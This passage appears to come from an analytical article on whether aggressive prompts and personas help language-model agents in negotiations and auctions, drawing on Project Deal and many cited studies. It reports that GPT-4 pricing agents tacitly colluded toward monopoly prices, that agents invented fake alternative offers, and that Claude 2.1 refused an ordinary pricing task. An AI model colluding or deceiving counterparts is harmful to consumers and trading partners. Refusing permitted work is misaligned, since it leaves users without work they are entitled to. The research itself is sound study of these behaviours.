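| Seller's price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the instructions had no effect. None of the p-values is close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, and aggressive buyers even paid slightly more. The price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic analyzed the chance of a sale separately.

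The ranges in the last column, calculated from the p-values, are wide for goods that typically cost $12. The data are consistent with an aggressive buyer saving as much as $3.30 per item. It is safer to conclude that 69 people trading cheap goods were too few to detect an effect of a couple of dollars than to conclude, as Anthropic does, that it "didn't really matter" how people told their agents to bargain.

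### The asking price

Before any adjustment, items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more. But in their interviews, those sellers had stated asking prices about $26 higher on average, and Anthropic attributes almost all of the $6 to this difference.

Anthropic adjusted for the asking price by measuring how much of the range between the seller's minimum and asking price the agent captured. Suppose a seller will accept $20 for a lamp, asks $60 and gets $40. The agent has captured half of the range. If the seller asks $100 for the same lamp and gets $60, the agent has again captured half, so the measure doesn't reflect the extra $20 the seller gained by asking for more.

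The unadjusted $6 isn't a fair estimate either. People who asked for more may have owned better things, and a snowboard sells for more than a bag of ping-pong balls whoever sells it. Each item had only one owner, so no item had both an aggressive and a gentle seller. The effect of the whole aggressive package, including the asking price, could be anywhere from zero to $6, or outside that range.

Anthropic reports the adjusted figure in dollars ($0.95), but describes the underlying regression as predicting a fraction of the range. This makes the size of the effect harder to interpret, though it doesn't affect the conclusion that the result was insignificant.

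### Opus, Haiku and the cowboy

The choice of model had a clearer effect on prices. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller (p = 0.030) and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (p = 0.015). Each difference is about an eighth of the average price. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. Anthropic cautions that it may have overestimated the price differences if Opus was better at finding promising trades.

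The participants barely noticed the difference between the two models. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They also rated the two models' deals as equally fair.

In one case, the opening price seems to explain why one model sold an item for more than another. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and came down to $35. The owner's instructions were the same both times, so the models must have chosen the opening prices themselves. A stronger model may therefore earn more partly by opening high, which people associate with aggressive sellers, without being told to be aggressive.

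Anthropic doesn't think its agents ignored their instructions. Its best evidence is an agent that an employee named Rowan asked to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck". The agent stayed in character while trying to buy a bicycle, tipping its dusty hat, wiping away tears and staring into the sunset. It also said in its advertisement that it had up to $100 to spend, which a careful buyer would have kept quiet.

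An Opus agent offered the cowboy an old folding bike for about $75. The cowboy pointed out that the tires and latch needed work and offered $55. The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the cowboy accepted. The cowboy got the same bike for $38 when Haiku was selling it.

The cowboy agent kept up its style of speech through a whole negotiation, but an agent told to "negotiate hard" could write tougher messages and still split the difference. Anthropic's published results don't include opening offers or the size of concessions by style, so it's unclear whether the instruction failed to change the bargaining or changed it without improving the price.

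### Playbooks for selling a Toyota

Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in tension with an experiment where prompts mattered a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for an agent that would negotiate over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal at $20,000 gave each side a surplus of $2,000. If they reached no deal, both got zero. These payoffs therefore include failed deals, unlike Anthropic's price figures.

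Each participant wrote a "strategic playbook" for both roles and could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting it. Their bonus rose with their agent's surplus, so everyone had the same goal. Everyone also negotiated over the same car, so aggressive participants could not get better prices just by having better goods to sell.

The researchers turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and found that the embeddings explained 63% of the variation in outcomes. The measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17%, although the agents never saw this information. Bronevetsky (2026) reports in *Agentic Interactions*, notes from a talk by Imas, that individual differences between writers accounted for 73% of the total variation. Using a better model made little difference. According to the abstract of the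 paper, also titled *Agentic Interactions* (2026), outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people who bargained for themselves.

None of this shows that aggressive prompts earned more, because an embedding captures everything in a playbook, including its advice on when to walk away, how fast to concede and what to say first. The prompts could explain most of the variation even if aggression had no effect. In the MIT tournament, earnings differed widely between agents, but dominance accounted for little of the difference.

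Anthropic's employees also only mentioned a bargaining style during a short interview about their belongings, while participants in the car experiment wrote a strategy, tested it and were paid for the results. Bronevetsky's notes describe the good prompts as rich accounts of strategy and goals, and the bad ones as little more than rigid limits such as a minimum price. A detailed prompt may also leave the model fewer decisions to make, which would help to explain why a better model added so little. Because an impasse scored zero, some of the difference between prompts may have come from how often they led to a deal rather than from the price.

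### Insults and begging

Two years before Project Deal, researchers had found higher payoffs from aggressive personas. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 one of two personas. They told the cunning persona to be sly, to get more than its opponent, and to humiliate and insult it, and they told the desperate persona to fake desperation and beg. Each persona played 80 games in each of three settings, always as the second player against a GPT-4 with no persona.

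In an ultimatum game that allowed counteroffers, two players divided $100. The cunning persona got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that had a winner, which the baseline never did. Yet it averaged around $49, almost the same as the baseline. The average includes impasses, where both players got nothing, but the 82% excludes them because neither player won. For example, a player who took $70 whenever it made a deal, and made one in 70% of its games, would also average $49.

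Bianchi and colleagues report that the desperate persona did better, raising payoffs by 20%. If insults and pleading can both win a larger share, ruthlessness can't be the only way to get the other side to concede.

Bianchi and colleagues also gave the personas to the buyer in a price negotiation, where the seller's cost was 40 and the buyer would pay up to 60. The personas improved the buyer's results here too, but there was little room for improvement. GPT-4 paid only 41 on average as a buyer without any persona in the researchers' comparison of models.

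*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* used the same two reservation prices with six later models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It had seven personas bargain with one another, each as both buyer and seller, over 1,737 games. The gains in the table are calculated from the reported prices and pessimistically assume that every draw was a failed deal worth nothing.

| Persona | Average price as seller | Seller's gain per game | Average price as buyer | Buyer's gain per game |
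|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 56.0 | 15.6 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
| Cunning | 55.1 | 14.6 | 47.0 | 12.7 |
| Selfish | 51.6 | 11.1 | 49.0 | 10.6 |
| Control | 47.5 | 6.7 | 51.0 | 8.2 |
| Desperate | 47.5 | 7.0 | 46.7 | 12.9 |
| Cooperative | 43.9 | 3.6 | 52.4 | 6.7 |
| Altruistic | 43.6 | 2.8 | 52.3 | 6.8 |

The calculation is needed because the study reports prices and win rates but no payoffs. It counts a game as a draw if the players failed to agree or if they agreed on exactly 50. The reported averages match the totals only if every draw counts as a price of 50, so the averages include failed deals as even splits. This barely matters, because draws made up only 4% of the competitive sellers' games and 9% of the control sellers'.

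This is the strongest evidence for a ruthless persona. Compared with the control, the competitive persona more than doubled the seller's gain and raised the buyer's by about 60%, even with failed deals counted as zero. Agents with this persona also closed at least as many deals as the control, whereas those given the hostile prompt that Keluskar and colleagues tested closed almost none.

The prompts' wording may explain that contrast. The example competitive prompt describes "a cutthroat negotiator who thrives on competition" and includes an instruction to spend as little as possible. A buyer with that goal still has a reason to buy the item, whereas the hostile adjectives that Keluskar and colleagues used give no such reason.

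But the competitive prompt also adds a goal that the control players may have lacked. In the sample game, the basic instructions tell the seller to sell the item and give its cost. They give the buyer the most it is willing to pay, but don't ask either side to get the best price. Bianchi and colleagues used nearly the same wording and found that GPT-3.5 took it as an order to sell at exactly 40 in 20% of its price games. Some of the competitive persona's advantage could therefore come from the goal rather than the character.

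Weak opponents probably helped too. In games that the seller won, the average price was 59.5, just below the most the buyer was supposed to pay. If the competitive sellers' losing games closed at about 41, the usual price when the buyer won, their winning games averaged about 63, which is a loss for the buyer. A persona doesn't need to bargain well to profit from buyers who accept such deals, and stronger models would be less likely to accept them.

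Begging helped buyers but made almost no difference for sellers. The wording of the prompt may explain this. In the sample game, the desperate seller is told to plead "to lower the ZUP you have to spend" (ZUP is the game's currency), which is a buyer's goal. If other desperate sellers had the same prompt, they were told to beg for a lower price when they needed a higher one.

### Agreeable bargainers

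If a kind persona concedes too easily, some of a ruthless persona's price advantage may come from not being kind. Huang and Hadfi (2024) developed a common way to test this by describing a bargainer with adjectives that psychologists link to the Big Five traits. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) used the same method to control personality in simulated price negotiations. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025) varied how agreeable a job candidate was and counted agreements separately from each side's points.

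*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found that more agreeable personas scored lower in disputes between a buyer and a seller. This held for GPT-4 in both roles. Among people in similar disputes, no personality trait was significantly linked to the score. So models told to be agreeable seem to make concessions more reliably than agreeable people do. The study analyzed walking away separately from the score, so the lower scores alone don't show whether agreeable personas got worse prices in completed deals.

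The result is consistent with the MIT tournament, where warm agents usually earned less from each deal but closed more of them. Research on people is also mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one experiment in which warm messages led to worse prices, and another in which showing positive emotion made people more likely to close deals and win concessions. In a third, angry negotiators won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

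### Opening prices and concessions

Aggressive bargaining is most likely to move a price through a more extreme opening and slower concessions. Bianchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.716 between the seller's opening price and the final price in GPT-4's negotiations. This overstates the effect of the opening, because the researchers varied the seller's costs, and a seller with higher costs would both open and finish higher. But they also found that GPT-4 tended to split the difference between the last two proposals, and a bargainer who does that will move toward the other side's offer, however extreme it is.

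Suppose a seller opens at 80, the buyer counters with 40, and each new proposal is the average of the last two. The proposals go 80, 40, 60, 50, 55, 52.5, and settle at about 53.3. In general, they settle at

*(opening price + 2 × first counteroffer) ÷ 3*

An extra dollar on the opening price then earns the seller 33 cents, and a dollar off the counteroffer saves the buyer 67 cents. If they agree at the first midpoint, as the cowboy and the bike seller did, a one-dollar change in either offer moves the price by 50 cents. The cowboy could probably have paid $60 by offering $45 instead of $55, regardless of how he talked.

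A seller can get a higher price by conceding more slowly. If the seller gives up only a quarter of the remaining gap each time while the buyer still gives up half, the price settles at 64 instead of 53.3. But a buyer who will pay at most 60 should never agree to 64. The seller has to notice when the buyer stops raising its offer and accept 60, or it will lose a sale that would have given it the entire surplus. Instructing the model never to back down makes that mistake more likely.

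Insults and cowboy talk affect the price only if they change what the other side offers, which they sometimes might. In the experiment by Luca and colleagues, sellers cut their prices faster for angry buyers, but the angry buyers then refused to buy. In Project Deal, the cowboy's tears don't seem to have affected the price, since it was exactly halfway between the two offers.

Models also have their own concession habits. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that GPT-4.1-nano tended to favor the seller and GPT-4o-mini the buyer, and that the models adapted poorly to the scenario. Some also used the aggressive tactic of inventing alternative offers to put pressure on the other side. If a short instruction about style leaves these habits in place, changing the model will affect the price more than changing the style, as it did in Project Deal.

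Bianchi and colleagues tested buyers who were willing to pay about ten times what the item had cost the seller. In 41% of games, compared with 11% for ordinary buyers, these buyers offered more than the seller had asked for, when they should have accepted the price or asked for a lower one. Telling them to be "self-interested" made no significant difference.

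## What aggressive bidding does to auction profits

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, so bidding aggressively doesn't move the price the way opening high can in bargaining. This makes bidding one's true value a dominant strategy. An aggressive bidder can win more often than a truthful one but can't expect to earn more, whatever the rivals bid.

Suppose three bidders have values spread evenly from $0 to $49, and the item is worth $30 to one of them. Her two rivals bid their true values. If she bids *b*, the chance that both rivals bid less is (*b* ÷ 49)². When she wins, the price she pays averages two thirds of *b*, so

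*average profit = (b ÷ 49)² × (30 − ⅔b)*

The table applies this formula to five bids. The figures follow from the assumptions above and don't come from an experiment.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Average profit per win | Average profit per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $21.60 | 19% | $15.60 | $3.03 |
| $30.00 (her value) | 37% | $10.00 | $3.75 |
| $38.40 | 61% | $4.40 | $2.70 |
| $45.00 | 84% | $0 | $0 |
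| $49.00 | 100% | −$2.67 | −$2.67 |

A bidder who raises her bid from $30 to $38.40 wins about 24 more auctions in every hundred, but she loses an average of $4.37 on each of those extra wins, so her overall profit falls by 28%. Small errors cost very little, and bidding $31 instead of $30 costs her about a cent per auction.

Aggressive bidding costs a bidder more when the others do it too. If all three bidders bid their true values, the winner earns $12.25 on average, which is the average gap between the highest and second-highest values. If all three bid $8.40 above their values, the same bidder wins but pays $8.40 more, so her average profit falls to $3.85.

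A hostile bidder has a reason to overbid, because a losing bid can set the winner's price. Suppose she knows that one rival will bid $45 and the other less than $30. If she bids $44 instead of $30, the winner pays $14 more. She gains no money, and if she has misjudged the rival, she may win the item for more than it is worth to her.

### A risk-seeking persona

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) ran this auction with three bidders and the same range of values on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. It measured how far each bid was from the bidder's value, not how much the bidder earned. Without a persona, all four models bid too low on average, by $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma. People in laboratory experiments tend to bid too high.

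The risk-seeking persona told the model that it would pay $6 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. With this persona, Claude overbid by $8.40 on average. The table shows the resulting $38.40 bid for a bidder who has a value of $30 and faces truthful rivals.

Zhu and colleagues describe the other three models as less affected, but their figures suggest that the persona improved those models' bids. The average absolute error across all four models rose only slightly, from $3.20 to $3.49. Claude's error was $2.02 without the persona and must have been at least $8.40 with it. If each model counts equally in the average, the other three models' average error must have fallen from about $3.60 to less than $1.90. Those models had been bidding too low, so higher bids were probably closer to what the items were worth to them.

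An aggressive persona can therefore help a timid bidder, but the gain is small. When the bidder with a value of $30 underbids by $1.90 instead of $3.60, her average profit rises by about 11 cents. Overbidding by $8.40 costs her $1.05.

A risk-seeking bidder enjoys gambles, while a ruthless one wants to come out ahead or hurt the others. Bidding one's value is still a dominant strategy for a bidder who loves risk, so the persona gave Claude no reason to bid high, but Claude seems to have treated "risk-seeking" as an instruction to do so.

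None of the auction studies cited here tests an explicitly ruthless bidder against a profit benchmark. In theory, no bid earns more than a truthful one in a second-price auction, but we don't know how far a ruthless persona would raise a model's bids or how much profit that would cost.

### What the bidders wrote

Each bidder wrote a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues searched the plans for revealing phrases. The table shows the results for the plans and the bids under six of the study's prompts.

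| Prompt | Language counted in the plans | Share of plans | Average bid error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking persona | Calls itself aggressive or competitive | 6% → 66% | $3.20 → $3.49 |
| Risk-averse persona | Talks about risk | 29% → 99% | $3.20 → $4.71 |
| "Consider the worst case for each bid" | Discusses the worst case | 2% → 43% | $3.24 → $3.07 |
| "What will the others do?" | Speculates about rivals | 28% → 43% | $3.16 → $3.93 |
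| States that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | Repeats that point | 0% → 0% | $3.20 → $1.95 |
| Lays out what happens if you win and if you lose | Mentions the second-price rule | 33% → 33% | $3.20 → $1.29 |

The risk-seeking persona made the plans sound far more aggressive but did not make the bids more accurate overall. Some of the new language may just repeat words from the prompt. The last two prompts improved the bids, but the plans showed no more sign of understanding the auction, and none of the 600 plans written after the fifth prompt repeated that prompt's point. Both improvements are statistically significant on their own but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all 20 prompts in the study.

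When a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it. The models went wrong in choosing the plan. Most often, they planned to bid just below value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, but in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, it can only lose items worth winning.

GPT-4o intended to bid below its value in 66% of its first-price plans and 68% of its second-price plans, so the payment rule had almost no effect on how often it planned to underbid. In one second-price auction, it bid $33.90 for an item worth $34 to "maximize my profit if I win". It was applying a first-price strategy, since lowering a winning bid can't increase profit when the winner pays the second-highest bid.

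Changing the auction format worked better than the personas. In an ascending version, the price rises in small steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. The winner still pays the price at which the last rival left. On average, all four models bid closer to their values in this version, and Gemma's average underbid fell from $5.30 to $0.30.

Zhu and colleagues also tested stronger models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), whose bids differed from their values by only about 3 cents on average. Since truthful bidding earns the most, a persona could lower these models' profits but not raise them. The results for these models cover different explanations of the rules, not the risk personas.

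One of those explanations led a strong model to make expensive mistakes. It replaced the words "second-highest bid" with a "price to win", set by the highest bid from any other player. Claude Sonnet 5 often took this for a first-price auction and correctly derived the best strategy for that auction, so its bids were $8.70 away from its value on average. The wording didn't affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

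### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, a higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit from each win. With three bidders and values spread evenly from zero, everyone bids two thirds of their value in equilibrium, meaning that no bidder can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models' bids with this equilibrium after telling the models only to maximize expected profit. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash usually bid too low in second-price auctions and too high in first-price ones. Of the first-price bids that clearly missed the equilibrium, 86% of GPT-4o's, 90% of Gemini's and 98% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's were above it. A persona that made these models bid higher would therefore tend to improve GPT-4o's and Gemini's bids in second-price auctions but worsen all three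 models' bids in first-price ones.

In the data from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o's first-price bids averaged 82% of its value. A rough calculation shows how bidding this aggressively reduces profit. Suppose three bidders all bid exactly 82% of their values, and one of them switches to two thirds of hers. She wins 22% of the auctions instead of a third, but her total profit rises by about 22%.

She has no reason to match her rivals' aggression. If both rivals bid a fixed share of their values, her chance of winning with a bid of *b* is proportional to *b*², so her expected profit on an item worth *v* to her is proportional to *b*²(*v* − *b*). This is highest when she bids two thirds of *v*, whatever share her rivals bid. If two thirds of *v* is more than their highest possible bid, she should bid only enough to beat that bid.

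### Choosing an agent that bids low

*Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions* (Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels, 2025) directly studies the choice of a bidding agent, using computed bidding strategies rather than language models. Two firms with values between 0 and 100 each choose their agent's attitude to risk, and the agents then play the equilibrium of the resulting auction.

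The labels are confusing because the risk-averse agent is the more aggressive one in a first-price auction. It bids higher to avoid losing, while a risk-seeking agent bids lower and gambles on winning at a low price. The table gives a firm's average profit for each combination of agents. The agents differ only slightly from risk-neutral.

| The firm's agent | Against a risk-averse rival | Against a risk-neutral rival | Against a risk-seeking rival |
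|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (bids higher) | 16.305 | 16.513 | 16.815 |
| Risk-neutral | 16.371 | 16.749 | 16.928 |
| Risk-seeking (bids lower) | 16.484 | 16.747 | 16.984 |

The aggressive agent earns the least against every rival. When the firms can choose stronger settings, both choosing the most risk-seeking agent available is an equilibrium, and each then earns 18.482. Both can profit from this choice because each agent knows the other's attitude to risk. If one is committed to bidding low, the other can also bid lower with less risk of losing. A firm whose rival couldn't observe or react to its choice would not get this benefit.

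In these results, an aggressive bidder can earn more than her rival but less than she would have earned by bidding less aggressively. A firm with a risk-averse agent earns 16.513 against a risk-neutral agent, which earns 16.371, but the firm would have earned 16.749 if it had also chosen a risk-neutral agent. Fixed strategies show the same pattern more clearly. If both bidders bid the equilibrium 50% of their values, each earns 16.7. If one bids 60% instead, she earns about 15.4 and her rival earns 13.9. She gives up 1.3 to lower her rival's profit by 2.8, which helps her if she wants to beat her rival but not if she is selfish and cares only about her own profit.

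The result changes in an all-pay auction, where the losers also pay their bids. A slightly risk-averse agent there earns 16.647 against a risk-neutral one, compared with 16.509 when both are risk-neutral. But if both firms choose slightly risk-averse agents, each earns only 16.134, so they face the same dilemma as two people who each write a selfish prompt for the prisoner's dilemma. Bichler and colleagues write that the equilibrium choice of agents increases the bidders' payoffs in both kinds of auction, but in their own figures for the all-pay auction, profits fall, to 14.242 at the most risk-averse setting. Aggression is only part of this result, since the risk-averse agent bids more for items it values highly and less for the others.

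Language models sometimes earn more by bidding less aggressively, even without a persona. In *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, models bid in repeated auctions where a platform posts a payout and bidders decide when to accept it. With only a few bidders, the models held out for payouts above the competitive level without communicating. As more bidders joined, their behavior became competitive again.

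### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, typically for something like an oil field, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder can only estimate that value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and is also the most likely to have overestimated. If she doesn't allow for this, she pays too much, which economists call the winner's curse.

Shah and colleagues gave each bidder an estimate that could be wrong by up to $20 in either direction. With three bidders, the highest estimate is $10 too high on average, and with ten it is about $16 too high. If all three bid their estimates, the winner of a first-price auction loses $10 on average. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the middle estimate, which is right on average, and so breaks even on average.

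All five models in the study deviated more from the benchmark in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions. GPT-5-mini, which played almost perfectly when each bidder knew her own value, deviated by 30% in the first-price auction and 15% in the second-price one. A model that can work out the right bid for a private value may still fail to consider what winning implies about its estimate.

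*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* (2026) tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents in common-value auctions. When their estimates were high, the agents bid somewhat below them but still too aggressively, and suffered the winner's curse. Showing them the results of earlier auctions reduced the problem. Nobody had told these agents to be ruthless, so a persona that raised their bids further would probably add to their losses when their estimates were high.

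The study also found that the equilibrium strategy may no longer be the best response when the other bidders are aggressive language models. Copying their bidding isn't necessarily better, because when rivals overbid for something of uncertain value, beating them can be an even stronger sign of having overpaid.

### Personas with a taste in houses

In *HARBOR*, Jiang, Xiong and Liu (2025) had three agents with limited budgets bid for ten houses, one after another. Each agent had a persona, such as a first-time buyer, a downsizing homeowner or an environmental activist. The persona affected which houses the agent wanted, and some of the houses suited each persona. The agents still had instructions to make a profit. The profit rate is an agent's profit as a share of what it would have earned by winning every house at its starting price.

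An agent without a persona had a profit rate of 34.56%, and the same agent with a persona had 31.75%. Jiang and colleagues explain that the persona drew the agent toward houses that suited its character and away from more profitable ones. When all three agents had the same persona, the agent's rate fell to 25.22%, because they were competing for the same houses. These are averages of only five runs, so the difference between the first two rates could be noise. That difference is also weak evidence about ruthlessness, since a persona can make an agent prefer houses with gardens without making it more or less aggressive.

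In another part of the experiment, the researchers gave one agent a menu of six moves, including one that comes closer to a ruthless tactic: raising the bid to "drain competitors' budgets". This can increase profits in a series of auctions, though not in a single one. If the agent makes a rival with $500,000 spend $450,000 on the first house, the rival can't compete for most of the others. But if the rival drops out early, the agent is left with an overpriced house.

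With full knowledge of its rivals' tastes, the agent had a profit rate of 26.18% without the menu and 35.81% with it. Its rivals' rates fell from about 25% to between 21% and 22%. But three of the menu's six moves were reasons to stop bidding, such as saving money for a better house or avoiding a bidding war. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from draining rivals' budgets and how much from knowing when to stop. The menu also gave the agent specific tactics for this auction, which a prompt like "you are a ruthless bidder" doesn't provide.

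### Sellers who ask for too little

Aggression is more likely to raise profits for sellers than for bidders. In Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, models sold items in second-price auctions and set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they would sell. An unsold item earned nothing. The bidders' values came from one of two distributions, with averages of 25 and 75.

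The standard formula puts the most profitable reserve price at about 42 for the first distribution and 63 for the second, however many bidders there are. The models' average reserve prices were between 16 and 23. A risk-seeking instruction raised these averages toward the most profitable prices. Feng and colleagues don't report profits with that instruction, so it is unclear whether the models gained from it.

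The possible gain is largest when there is only one bidder, because no rival bid can push up the price. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average reserve of 2. If the bidder's value comes from the lower distribution, a reserve of 2 earns the seller about 1.5 on average, while a reserve of 42 earns about 10.5. With ten bidders, the reserve matters much less because competition usually raises the price.

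## Profit goals and stronger models compared with personas

A seller with no competitors only has to find the most profitable price, so this job is a simple test of whether any prompt can make a model maximize profit effectively. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave it to five models. Their prompt tells the model to put the user's long-run profit above everything else, without assigning it a character. Each model was given its costs but had to estimate how many people would buy at each price from the results of earlier rounds and its own notes.

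GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs. Over the next 200 rounds, it captured 99% of the highest possible profit 96% of the time. A plain instruction to make money can therefore be enough for a model to maximize profit, at least in an easy task. GPT-3.5, Claude Instant, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 received the same instruction, but none of them settled on the best price. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, at one point explaining that its advice could manipulate prices. GPT-4 found the best price in all 12 runs when it could keep its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

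### Two sellers who both want profit

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents sold similar products for 300 rounds. They could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was a program. The table shows what they could earn per round, calculated from the study's demand formula with a unit cost of 1.

| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
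|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| One undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves. A seller who undercuts the other gains about 7 in the first round, but if this starts a price war down to the competitive price, each seller loses about 11 in every later round.

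Fish and colleagues told the agent to maximize long-run profit in two versions of the prompt. In the first, they repeated the goal and warned against "actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged the agent to explore "possibly risky or aggressive options" and reminded it that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices rose above the competitive level with both versions. With the first, prices sometimes rose above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, the average profit was 28.6, a little over halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels.

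The more aggressive wording therefore earned less when both sellers had it. When the researchers gave the two sellers different versions, the one with the aggressive wording charged less and earned more than its rival. Aggressive strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma similarly beat cooperative opponents but earned less than two cooperators would have. Earning more than its rival doesn't show that the seller was better off with the aggressive wording, because Fish and colleagues don't report whether it earned more than it would have with the other prompt against the same rival.

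The wording may have mattered because it changed what the agents wrote in their notes. Agents with the first prompt wrote more about avoiding price wars and keeping prices steady, while agents with the second wrote more about undercutting. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding price wars raised the next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and one about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

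Agents can earn close to the monopoly profit without playing their best responses. With the first prompt, an agent lowered its price by only about 0.10 for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous round. Because agents also tended to stay near their own last price, a permanent cut of 1.00 would eventually lower the rival's price by about 0.20. At that rate, if a seller cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, its rival would drop only to about 1.87, and the seller would keep earning about 39 per round instead of 34. This is a rough extrapolation from ordinary price movements, and a rival might react much more strongly to a deep cut. But it suggests that the agents avoided undercutting more than the likely retaliation justified, and that a truly ruthless seller could have taken advantage of them.

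The team repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average profit was 27.2, still well above the competitive level but lower than GPT-4's with the same prompt. A 2025 follow-up, also led by Fish, found that Claude and Gemini models showed the same tendency to varying degrees.

Another variation shows that a prompt's effect is hard to predict. The researchers told agents to prefer early profit to later profit, which should make them more likely to undercut each other despite the risk of a future price war. But the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689 for the second prompt), and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often.

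### A sentence about winning and a sentence about profit

Wording had an even larger effect in repeated first-price auctions. Two GPT-4 agents bid for an item that was worth the same known amount to both. The researchers again told them to maximize long-run profit, and added one of two true statements to the prompt, either that "lower bids will lead to lower payments and thus higher profits" or that "higher bids will make you more likely to win".

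Agents given the sentence about lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. Agents given the sentence about winning earned 0.6%. They had little chance of profit because both they and their rivals bid almost the full value. Even the first group earned far less than the maximum. If both agents had bid almost nothing, each would have won half of the auctions and earned an average of about 50% of the value.

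The sentence about winning is closer to what a ruthless bidder would care about, and it nearly eliminated the profit. The sentence that led to higher profit drew attention to how a bid affects what the winner keeps, much like the payoff explanations that made bids more accurate in second-price auctions.

### Changing the situation instead of the character

Fish and colleagues compared different profit instructions but did not test personas. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared personas with two other ways of making a model keep more money. It used open models and a version of the dictator game in which the recipient can refuse the gift, but the giver keeps everything if they do. Giving nothing is therefore always the most profitable choice, yet most of the models offered about half.

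The personas were 60 fictional Americans with jobs, hobbies and home towns, including a 54-year-old secretary with an "occasional competitive streak". For Google's Gemma 3, the choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in offers, but for six other models it explained less than 6%. Gemma had given nothing without a persona, so the personas made it more generous. The other models mostly kept making fair offers and justified them in character. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and wrote that this "aligns with my professional values".

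None of these characters was ruthless. The result shows that a biography has little effect on how much a model gives, but it is weak evidence about prompts that directly describe selfishness. Such prompts sharply reduced giving in Phelps and Russell's experiment.

Some models became far more selfish when they only had to give advice. The table shows the predicted share of the money offered, calculated from the study's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for an explanation.

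| Model | Advises the giver | Plays the giver ("Player A") | Plays the giver ("you") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout recommended giving almost nothing when it was an adviser, but offered nearly half when it was the giver. The model could evidently find the profitable answer, but putting it in the role of a player made it stop choosing it. Anyone who wants such a model to maximize profit might do better to ask it what a player should do than to assign it the player's role.

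Cook and colleagues also disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs are the same as before, so the best discount is zero. Both Llama 4 models now chose zero, and the other models' discounts generally moved toward zero as the descriptions became more technical and anonymous. The models' written reasoning suggests that the disguise worked partly by keeping them from recalling research on how people play the dictator game.

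The third method was a control vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to steer it, as Sun and Zhang did. Cook and colleagues found the pattern by comparing the model's activity when a prompt called it "a rationally optimizing agent" with its activity when the prompt called it "a fair and equitable agent". Adding the vector moved offers toward zero, and subtracting it moved them toward an even split. They built the vector from the currency version of the dictator game, but it also worked in the ordinary version.

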